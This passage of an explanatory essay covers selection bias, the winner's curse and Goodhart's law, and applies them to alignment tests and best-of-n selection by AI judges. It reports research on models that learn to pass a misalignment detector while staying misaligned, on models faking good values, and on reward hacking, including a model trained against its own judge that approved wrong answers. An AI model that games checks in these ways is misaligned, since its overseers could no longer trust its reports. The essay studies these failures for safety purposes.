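The evaluator who doesn't know about the second reading is no worse off, since the two kinds of mistake still add up to 32 percent. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this holds for any symmetric error distribution when the evaluator starts out undecided. With 16 readings, knowing about the selection cuts mistakes to a fifth, while an unaware evaluator makes far more of them. Di Tillio and colleagues also find that an evaluator who knows that some selection took place, but not how much, generally loses part of the benefit.

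They also warn against confusing this kind of selection with a filter, which looks similar because it also pushes the reported readings upward. If the evaluator sees only readings above a fixed threshold and errors follow a bell curve, selection reduces the information, even if the evaluator knows the threshold.

### A wrong prior or a wrong error model

The table shows what happens when the analyst has the selection process wrong. A Bayesian also needs the right prior and error model. In the earlier example of the best of 16 candidates, the analyst might believe that the errors have variance 1 and halve every score when the true variance is different.

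| True error variance | Average winning score | Analyst's estimate | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 1.97 | 0.79 |

A noisier check produces higher winning scores from worse winners, so the analyst's estimate rises as the evidence gets weaker. For a candidate drawn at random, the error from halving the score averages out to zero, because positive and negative scores are equally common and halving overestimates candidates with positive scores and underestimates those with negative ones. Picking the top scorer leaves only candidates that halving overestimates.

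The analyst might notice a problem because the scores would be more spread out than expected. But a total variance of 5 could be 4 parts quality and 1 part error, or the reverse, and the analyst can't tell which from one round of scores. Repeating the check would separate the two only if the error is random. If the error is systematic, with a variance of 1, every repeat will give the same scores, and the analyst will conclude that the check has no error and take the winner's score of 2.50 as its quality, when its expected quality is 1.25.

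A flat prior, which treats every value as equally likely, can fail in a less obvious way. Analysts often choose it to stay neutral, and without selection it is usually harmless. But it puts nearly all its weight on qualities that are huge compared with the error, and the scores of such candidates need no shrinking. So, as Rasines and Young explain, an analyst who adopts it has in effect assumed that selection does no damage. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 genes, selected the 932 with the most extreme readings and computed an interval for each that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. With the right prior, 95.3 percent of the selected genes' intervals contained the true value. With a flat prior, 95.1 percent of the intervals for all the genes did, but only 65.4 percent of those for the selected genes.

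Dawid accepted this weakness. In a comment passed on for the discussion of Senn's post, he wrote that when someone chooses what to estimate after seeing the data, the answer's sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated".

In a large pool, the scores themselves can partly replace the prior. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a formula that Herbert Robbins published in 1956. For bell-curve errors with a known variance v, it is

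expected q given s = s + v × (slope of log f at s)

where f is the distribution of scores over the whole pool. In the running example, log f is −s²/4 plus a constant, its slope is −s/2, and the formula returns s/2 without any mention of a prior. Geneticists use it to correct the estimated effects of the gene variants that stand out in a search of the genome, according to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*. It requires the losers' scores as well as the winner's, so a developer who keeps only the best of n outputs has thrown away the data needed for the correction. It also requires v, and that has to come from somewhere else.

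The rule against using data twice still applies when the prior is estimated from the data and the estimate needs a margin of error. García Rasines warns in *Notes. Week 5*, a set of lecture slides, that using the same data to estimate the prior and compute the intervals isn't valid. As a fix, the slides describe dividing the observations into groups and estimating the prior for each group from the others.

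### What is left of the dispute

Bayesians and frequentists agree that in the circular case, repeating a deterministic check adds no evidence, so a Bayesian's estimate stays at s/2. They also agree that the winner's quality is probably not 2.50. They disagree over whether the first reading needs a special discount because of selection, and over what to do with that reading once better evidence arrives.

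Suppose the winner scored 2.50, and a second reading with an independent error comes back at 0.50. An analyst who follows the strict rule discards the first reading, because it was used to select the winner, and reports 0.50. A Bayesian uses both readings, and with all variances equal to 1, the expected quality is (2.50 + 0.50)/3, or 1.00. If the model is right, the Bayesian estimate is more accurate, with an error standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 1 for the second reading alone.

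If the model is wrong, the strict rule can do better. When the true error variance is 4 but the analyst believes it is 1, the analyst's Bayesian estimate from the two readings averages 1.58 for a winner whose expected quality is 0.79. The second reading alone averages 0.79, whatever the analyst believes about the variance.

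## The case that it matters whether candidates were sampled or shaped to pass

Most of the Bayesian calculations so far assumed that the candidates' quality was fixed before anyone applied the check, and that the check only sorted them. In the March 2025 Alignment Forum post on misalignment detectors, Matt MacDermott argued that a check can keep its value when developers use it to sort candidates but lose nearly all of it when they use it to change them.

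### Discarding failures or training them away

A developer has a list of ideas for training an AI and a test for alignment. The figures are the same as for the pool of 1,000: one idea in ten yields an aligned model, and the test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to shape its behavior, can make any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while remaining misaligned.

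The developer could use the test during training by adding a penalty for failing it. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to avoid the penalty, and for a misaligned model, the nearest model that passes is another misaligned one. Nearly every model will pass, but about 10 percent will be aligned, the same share as without the test. MacDermott presents this outcome as likely rather than proven, since nobody can be sure how the penalty will alter training.

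The other option is to test the model only after training. If it fails, the developer discards it, picks another idea at random and trains a new model, repeating this until one passes. Here the figure of 50 percent does follow mathematically, because the model that passes is a random draw from all those that would pass. This option takes more training, since only 18 percent of models pass and the developer will need between five and six runs on average.

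In the circular case described at the start, the first pass was informative and only the repeat told us nothing new. Training against the test makes even the first pass uninformative, because good and bad models alike learn to pass.

MacDermott illustrates the difference with Alice and Bob, who each want to give £1 million to someone who speaks French and will accept anyone who can translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stands on a street corner and asks people until one can do it, and that person very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase. The first person to walk past asks ChatGPT for the translation and collects the money, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

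Sampling doesn't make a poor test good. If only one idea in a hundred produces an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1 percent to about 2 percent. MacDermott accepts this. The post argues against the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop development or train against the detector, and it offers discarding the model as a third choice.

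### Ideas that fail together

Readers of the post objected that training ideas don't have independent 10 percent chances of working. They come from the same community and rely on similar data, so they may mostly work or mostly fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. Each failed test is then evidence against all the remaining ideas, so a pass is less convincing the more failures precede it.

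| Attempt that passes | Chance the model is aligned, if ideas succeed separately | Chance the model is aligned, if all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 1% |

In the second case, a developer who keeps trying until something passes will end up with an aligned model 10 percent of the time, which is no better than training against the test. Senn's exception for repeated readings of one treatment applies here too, because the developer is in effect testing the same thing repeatedly. MacDermott's argument therefore holds only if some of the ideas work and others don't.

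It also assumes that the developer picks ideas at random, which MacDermott admits engineers don't do. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score, not just a pass. Suppose that one idea in ten teaches models to pass regardless of their aims, without making them any more likely to be aligned. If the developer picks at random, about 35 percent of the models that pass will be aligned. But those ideas produce a pass every time, while the rest do so 18 percent of the time. An engineer who returns to whatever has scored well will soon use almost nothing but the ideas that always pass. The aligned share of passing models then falls toward 10 percent, even though nobody has trained on the test.

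MacDermott defends this practice by arguing that engineers who choose models this way overfit to the reserved data much less in practice than training does. That seems right for a search of a few dozen runs, because training would apply the test at every step, but the argument seems weaker for an automated search of many thousands of runs.

### Training on the test anyway

Another forum member replied that holding a test back is not always better, because training on the test can change the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested, as well as the likelihood ratio of a pass. In MacDermott's example, training lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1 and leaves the prior odds at 1:9. But if training also raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent, it would work better than discarding failures, which raises the share only to 50 percent.

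According to the reply, this might happen because a model early in training may be too weak to fake good values, and the values it acquires then may persist. (Adults can fake signs of good character that are reliable in children.) A developer could ask weak models whether they are aligned, keep only those that say yes, and continue training them on tasks that honest models find easier to learn. By the end, any model could give the right answer, but the early selection might have done some good. Cost also limits selection, because a company won't discard many models if each training run costs $10 billion.

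The reply also recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to identify bad ideas, then dropping them. This is more efficient than continuing to draw from the whole list. But the developer is then following past scores, like the engineer, so the method works only as long as few of the ideas produce models that pass without being aligned.

These points refute any general rule against training on a test, but a test that has been trained on still isn't good evidence. If a developer trains on it and hopes that 60 percent of the resulting models are aligned, all of them will pass, but they would also all pass if only 10 percent were aligned. To tell the difference, the developer needs a check that wasn't used in training.

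### When the trait comes with the sign

Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk have asked more generally when selecting for an indicator also brings the trait it indicated. The answer depends largely on how hard it is to produce the indicator without the trait. A grower who breeds melons for a sweet taste gets sugar, because melons have no other way to be sweet, but a soft drink company can get the same taste with saccharin. A merchant who judges gold coins by their color will end up with gilded brass. Weighing and measuring the coins will catch the brass, which is less than half as dense as gold, but not tungsten, which has almost exactly gold's density.

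Warning colors work the same way. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) uses the standard example of the viceroy butterfly, which evolved to look like the monarch because predators avoid the monarch's poison. The viceroy can grow the wing pattern without making the poison, so the resemblance alone is no reason to think the viceroy is toxic, though it may be toxic to some predators. If the easiest way to grow the pattern involved a poisonous chemical, selection for the pattern would have made the viceroy poisonous too.

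A more demanding check makes it more likely that candidates shaped to pass it will acquire the real trait. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that an organism under evolutionary pressure to behave as if it had a long-term memory will probably evolve one. They add that only an observer with godlike powers could force a mimic to acquire the real trait in every case, and that most observers are easier to fool.

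### Weeds that look like crops

Farmers who weed rice by hand pull up the seedlings that don't look like rice. Barnyard grasses are the most common weeds in rice paddies, according to *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, and some have come to look so much like young rice that weeders often miss them. Winnowing, in which farmers toss the harvest in moving air to blow away lighter material, has had a similar effect. Gold-of-pleasure, a weed of flax fields, evolved seeds that travel through the air much as flax seeds do, so farmers sowed them with the next crop.

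Within a single season, weeding is the kind of sampling MacDermott recommends, because weeders discard the plants that fail and don't alter any. But the survivors produce the next season's weeds. Suppose that 1 percent of the weeds look like rice at first, that weeders miss 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others, and that seedlings resemble their parents. The odds that a weed looks like rice then grow ninefold each season. Weeders miss 11 percent of all weeds in the first season, 17 percent in the second, 46 percent in the third and 80 percent in the fourth, although their skill hasn't changed. Sampling turns into shaping once the candidates that pass determine what the next candidates will be like. Developers risk the same thing when they train a new model on outputs that a judge has accepted.

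Looking like rice did not make the weeds useful. Farmers have domesticated at least two species of barnyard grass as millets, but weeders judge seedlings by their leaves and so put no selection pressure on the grain. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov argued in the early twentieth century that rye, by contrast, began as a weed of wheat and barley and became a crop. Harvesting and winnowing favored rye plants with large seeds that stayed on the ear until the farmer cut them, both traits that farmers want in a cereal. Rye eventually became a crop because the check it had to pass was partly on the grain.

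A check that ignores appearance can also lose its value with use. Herbicides kill plants regardless of appearance, but a genetic comparison of 737 barnyard grasses and millets from 16 rice-producing countries found multiple weed mutations that protect the part of the plant's chemistry that the herbicide attacks.

### Imitated signs of consciousness

Schwitzgebel and Pober use mimicry to argue about whether AI systems are conscious. In their account, mimicry involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has an observable feature, S1, that normally indicates another feature, F. The mimic has a similar observable feature, S2, because of how a receiver who treats S1 as a sign of F will react to the resemblance. For example, people who say "hello" usually intend to greet someone, but a toy says it because children recognize the sound, and this explanation doesn't require the toy to intend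 anything.

They argue that language models are also mimics, though more complicated ones. The first and largest stage of training rewards a model only for matching human text. Its answers would have changed if the texts had been different, but not if the world had been different and the texts the same. So when a model describes a feeling, the best explanation is that people write such descriptions, and the feeling itself plays no part in that explanation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts models with animals, which did not acquire their signs of pain by imitating creatures in pain. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, adds that reports of feelings are good evidence in humans partly because much other evidence, from brains, bodies and development, supports them.

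Schwitzgebel and Pober argue only that humanlike behavior is not enough to infer that language models are conscious. They don't claim to show that the models lack consciousness. Schwitzgebel's book manuscript *AI and Consciousness* compares this to a zoo whose keepers care only about displaying something that looks like a zebra. A visitor who knows this can't rule out that the animal is a painted mule, but hasn't learned that it is one. The two philosophers would by default regard an alien visitor as conscious based on behavior no more sophisticated than a robot's, because the alien presumably did not come to behave that way by imitating anyone. On their view, an entity's history affects what people can justifiably believe about its consciousness, whether or not it affects consciousness itself.

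Probably the best reply comes from Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, who argue that behavior is how anyone attributes consciousness to anything. People judge one another by it, and scientists identified the brain activity that goes with consciousness by comparing it with what people did and reported. For consciousness C and behavior B, they use Bayes' rule:

P(C given B) = P(B given C) × P(C) / P(B)

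A machine physically so unlike humans starts with a low P(C), so reaching the same conclusion takes more behavioral evidence, but on this view behavior still counts. They also reject the familiar objection that a machine could hold a conversation by looking up prepared answers, because no physical machine could store and search enough of them. Prompt, sensible replies to almost any question therefore rule out that mechanism. Like the point about memory, this is an argument that some behavior is too demanding to fake with limited resources.

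But the formula is also compatible with the mimicry argument, because P(B) includes the chance that a system without consciousness would show the behavior, and training on human text raises that chance. Palminteri and Wu themselves say that fluent conversation was strong evidence when only conscious beings could manage it, and that it is becoming weaker as language models spread. They also accept that training systems to display signs of consciousness makes it hard to find behavior that is still diagnostic. The remaining disagreement is over how many behaviors imitation has not made more likely.

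In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro argues that anyone who dismisses a performance as mimicry should say in advance what evidence would change their mind, and apply the same standard to humans and animals. The paper concerns intelligence and sets consciousness aside, but the demand is fair for both. Schwitzgebel and Pober can partly meet it. They accept that their argument would not apply to a system trained mainly on its success in the world, much as AlphaGo learned Go by playing against itself. They also accept that someone might show that a particular behavior requires consciousness. The first condition concerns how a system was trained, so nothing an existing language model does could satisfy it.

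### Goodhart's law from sampling to shaping

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene, and adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own.

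Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the winner's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to deal with, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount the score.

In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores come from conditions in which the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect of selection depends heavily on how the measure's errors are distributed. Selecting for the measure does little harm if the errors follow a bell curve, but if very large errors are common enough, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse candidates.

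Rare malfunctions are enough for this to happen. In the earlier example, quality and error both have variance 1. Suppose the check malfunctions on one candidate in a hundred, giving errors ten times as large as usual. A candidate picked at random from those that score above 2.5 has an expected quality of about 1.4. The top scorer among 1,000 has an expected quality of only about 0.2, even though nobody shaped the candidates to pass, because the check has nearly always malfunctioned on it. MacDermott's case for sampling is therefore stronger for a developer who accepts the first candidate to reach a pass mark than for one who searches for the highest score.

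Shaping candidates involves an intervention, which makes it a case of causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose students take two tests with related scores. If the teacher drills general test-taking skills, both scores may rise, but one will become a poorer guide to the other. MacDermott's penalty for failing the test is also an intervention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving a reward model, which scores a language model's answers and so provides the score the language model is trained to raise. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may then write longer answers that are no more informative. The same paper predicts a similar result from only selecting the answers that the reward model scores highest, which Manheim and Garrabrant would class as regressional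 or extremal Goodhart because nobody has intervened.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone else does the shaping. Bob's passers-by are an example, as are the people in colonial India who, in a possibly apocryphal story, bred cobras to collect a government reward for dead ones. The adversary can use whichever of the other three mechanisms the check is worst at detecting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models that were too weak to manipulate their judge deliberately, and warned that its measurements might stop applying once models could.

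## Best-of-n selection by an AI judge

Best-of-n selection samples n answers from a language model and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without changing the model. This guarantees that the winner scores at least as high as the other answers, but whether it is also more likely to be right than an answer picked at random depends on the judge, the pool of answers and the size of n.

### How far selection moves the answers

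Researchers measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made them. Suppose someone ranks every answer the model might write by the judge's score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. A random answer is equally likely to have any u from 0 to 1. The winner is at u only if the other n − 1 answers fall below it, so its density there is n·u^(n−1), and

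KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound and not always exact. For example, if a model writes the same answer 16 times, the judge has nothing to choose between, and the true divergence is zero.

The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the judge. A judge that ranked answers alphabetically would shift the output distribution as far as one that ranked them by correctness. But selection limits the harm a bad judge can do. The density n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n, so best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it was, while training against the same judge has no such limit. If the model writes some bizarre answer once in a million tries, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in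 a million.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

To find out whether quality rises with the score, someone has to measure it separately, and human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned its preferences from 90,000 of them. The proxies then selected answers, and the gold model graded the winners. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score was

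R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their winners kept improving for longer.

The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the highest scores go to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because under the shrinkage rule a higher score always means higher expected quality.

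An imperfect judge doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues describe four ways quality can change as n grows: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The shape depends on how good the answers are at each level of the judge's ranking. If t(u) is the average quality at rank u, the winner's expected quality is ∫ t(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, which depends increasingly on the very top of the ranking as n grows.

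Suppose that 20 percent of the answers in the bottom half of the judge's ranking are correct. In the top half, 60 percent are correct, except in the top 1 percent, where the answers fool the judge and only 10 percent are correct. A random answer is then correct about 40 percent of the time, the judge's top pick from 8 answers about 56 percent, from 16 about 53 percent, and from 100 about 28 percent. A developer who tried only small pools would conclude that selection works, which is true for pools of that size.

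A newer version of the gold-model experiment found substantial gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and tested the proxies on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to each. The best gold score that selection could reach kept rising as the proxy learned from more comparisons, roughly in line with √(log M), where M is their number. This is slow growth, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. They also prove that in a simplified model the gain can't exceed

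σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum depends on how hard the judge selects, and the second on how much the judge could have learned. For best-of-16, the first term limits the gain to 1.92σ, slightly more than the 1.77σ that a perfect judge would get from bell-curve qualities. Once K exceeds the second term, a larger pool doesn't raise the ceiling.

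In both experiments, the gold model supplied both the proxies' training labels and the final grades. If it overrated confident answers, the proxies would have learned to do the same, and this error would have appeared in the results as higher quality.

### When large errors cancel the gain

When only answers with very high scores are selected, their quality depends on how often the judge makes huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an independent error and considers only answers that score above a threshold. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with quality, the average quality of the selected answers approaches that of a random answer as the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently thin tails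 and quality has no upper limit, the average quality rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, to score 16,000 answers from a small Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. This is mildly reassuring, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed as well. A sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about one-in-a-million errors, but those will rarely appear in best-of-16 selection. The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues themselves expect it to fail in practice.

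Best-of-n is also less exposed to this problem than training. When scores are heavy-tailed, training can make a few extreme answers slightly more common and so raise the average score enormously while barely changing the model's overall output. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad family of such distributions, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits score inflation but doesn't guarantee that the selected answers are good.

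Many judges score answers out of 100 or only accept or reject them, which limits how large their errors can be. Selection can still fail, because wrong answers may get the top score along with the right ones.

### Sixteen programs for each problem

Zhou tested this kind of judge against a hidden anchor, the paper's term for a test of correctness that the judge never sees and that plays no part in selection. Here the anchor was a set of unit tests, which run a program and check its output. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming exercises. It then judged all 1,920 programs itself, seeing only the problem and the code.

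With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47 percent of the programs and 27 percent passed the tests, so the judge–truth gap was 0.20. When the judge chose from 16 programs per problem, it accepted about 88 percent of the chosen programs, but only 29 percent passed the tests. The gap grew to 0.588, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.506 to 0.669. In a smaller test on 30 competition math problems, where a different model judged its own answers, the gap with 16 candidates was 0.348.

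A judge will almost certainly accept at least one program from a large enough pool, even if every program is wrong. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of accepting each wrong program, it will accept at least one out of 16 about 81 percent of the time.

The gap follows from the judge's two error rates. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR of all answers. Subtracting a leaves

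gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

Since FPR is at most 1, the gap is at most 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. For the programs chosen from 16, this limit was 0.71. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, a judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, so the possible overstatement is largest on questions the model usually gets wrong.

The gap can also be negative, and a judge with a negative gap may be the better one to select with. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language model judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers to a set of math problems and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a specialized reward model, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. If 30 percent of answers are correct, the gap is about +0.19 for the first judge and −0.10 for the second. Yet an answer that the first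 accepts is correct about 52 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the second. (The second judge faced artificially corrupted answers, which may have been easier to reject.)

Zhou had other models judge the same 1,920 programs and gave some of these models both strict and lenient instructions. The table shows the gap for programs chosen from 16 candidates.

| Judge | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
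|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (wrote the programs) | 0.588 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

The programs and unit tests stayed the same, so the change in Llama's gap from −0.106 to 0.722 came entirely from the wording of its instructions. Someone who saw only Llama's acceptance rate could easily think the programs had changed.

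### Why accuracy barely moved

Qwen3-1.7B has some ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. In a related audit on the same problems, it accepted about 88 percent of correct programs and 45 percent of wrong ones. If 27 percent of programs are correct, those rates imply that about 42 percent of accepted programs are correct, well above the 29 percent that selection achieved.

The likely reason is that the judge chooses only among programs for the same problem. If a model always solves some problems and never solves others, a judge can tell the two groups apart perfectly without improving any choice. Selection can raise accuracy only on problems where the pool contains both correct and wrong programs. The gap of 0.588 therefore measures how far the judge's approval overstates quality, but it doesn't measure how much better a perfect judge would have done.

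Even when the pool contains a correct answer, the selector often misses it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on math, code and formal proofs, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as models made more attempts, while the accuracy of selection by reward model or majority vote leveled off well below it.

A pass is also weaker evidence when it follows many failures, as it was for training ideas that fail together. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as (1 − a) × FPR divided by the acceptance rate, where a is the share of all answers that are correct and FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If it accepts one answer in four, about 3 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the problem is so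 hard that it accepts only one in 50, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers found more false positives among those that had taken more attempts.

### Why a panel accepts the same mistakes

One possible remedy is to use several judges from different developers and accept a program only if all of them accept it. In Zhou's audit of the coding problems, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5 percent of wrong programs, Gemma-3-12B 60.0 percent and Qwen3-8B 25.7 percent. If their errors were independent, all three would accept about 7 percent of the wrong programs, but they accepted 16.4 percent. Requiring agreement therefore let through fewer wrong programs than the strictest judge alone, but more than twice as many as it would have if the errors were independent.

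Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Each judge's false-positive rate is then 45 percent. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 9 percent of the time. Because they all respond to plausibility, they all accept 51 percent of the plausible wrong answers and almost none of the others, or 26 percent overall. Selection favors plausible answers, which raises the panel's false-positive rate further, to 51 percent if only plausible answers remain. A majority vote has the same weakness, as does any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection.

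Training a model against a judge can remove almost all the benefit of adding more judges. In another experiment, Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school math problems, rewarding it for answers it judged correct. Zhou kept accuracy low by requiring a short answer format that limited the model's reasoning. The share of its own answers that the model approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its true accuracy stayed near 20 percent. In one run, a panel of three model families accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers after training, barely fewer than the 57 percent its strictest member accepted alone. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

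Repeating a check can still help when the judge misses errors by chance. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) had a language model check the same proof several times and rejected the proof if any check found an error. This worked better as the number of checks grew, while majority voting hardly helped. Suppose each check has a 30 percent chance of finding an error in a flawed proof and a 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound one. With five checks, at least one will find the error 83 percent of the time, and at least one will reject a sound proof about 10 percent of the time. A majority of the five will find the error only 16 percent of the time, which is worse than a single check.

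These figures assume that each check has an independent chance of noticing the error. Repeating a check removes only the judge's random error. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 scores instead of using one raised a judge's accuracy only from 74.7 to 77.5 percent.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou got much better results with commit-first judging, in which the judge must write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. If the candidate doesn't influence the judge's answer and the judge accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only when it has reached the same wrong answer itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions.

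Qwen3-4B judged math answers produced by training. Working alone, it could solve the problems 93 percent of the time, so if it solved them independently before scoring, it should accept at most 7 percent of wrong answers. When told to solve each problem itself before scoring the candidate's answer, it accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers, so the candidate's answer must have been influencing its solution. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the candidate's still in view, the rate fell to 1.2 percent.

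The improvement on the coding problems was smaller. Many programs can solve the same problem, so the judge couldn't check a candidate by exact match. It sketched its own algorithm and compared the candidate with that. The table gives the gap for programs chosen from 16 candidates.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 |
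| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 |

The smallest judge did worse because most of its own solutions were wrong, and comparing a program with a wrong solution doesn't help. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch gave a similar pattern, with a gap of 0.664 for the smallest judge. Commit-first judging therefore makes sense only when the judge can solve the problem, and even then it won't catch mistakes that the judge and the candidate share.

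The 8B judge's result also shows why testing a judge on single answers can be misleading. With commit-first judging, its gap fell to zero on one program per problem but was 0.227 when there were 16 programs to choose from. The judge still accepted some wrong programs, and some of these were selected from the 16.

### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

To find out whether winners are better, one can compare the judge's choice with a random choice and with the best answer in the pool. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, does this with

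recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is an average quality. A recovery of 0 means that the judge does no better than chance, and 100 percent means that it always finds the best answer or one equally good.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from differently configured Llama models. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100, and reference scores from the dataset measured their quality. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable, but recovery was only 21.0 percent. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

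Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge can detect this without being able to tell which of four answers to the same prompt is best. The correlation fell to 0.27 once each prompt's average was removed. GPT-5 also gave only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time.

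Five judges that scored a shared sample of 500 prompts varied widely.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, as the bell-curve model predicts. If scores and qualities follow bell curves with correlation r, the top scorer's expected advantage over an average answer is r times that of the best answer, whatever the pool size. In this model, a judge with a correlation of 0.27 picks better answers than random choice would on average, but it captures only about a quarter of the available improvement.

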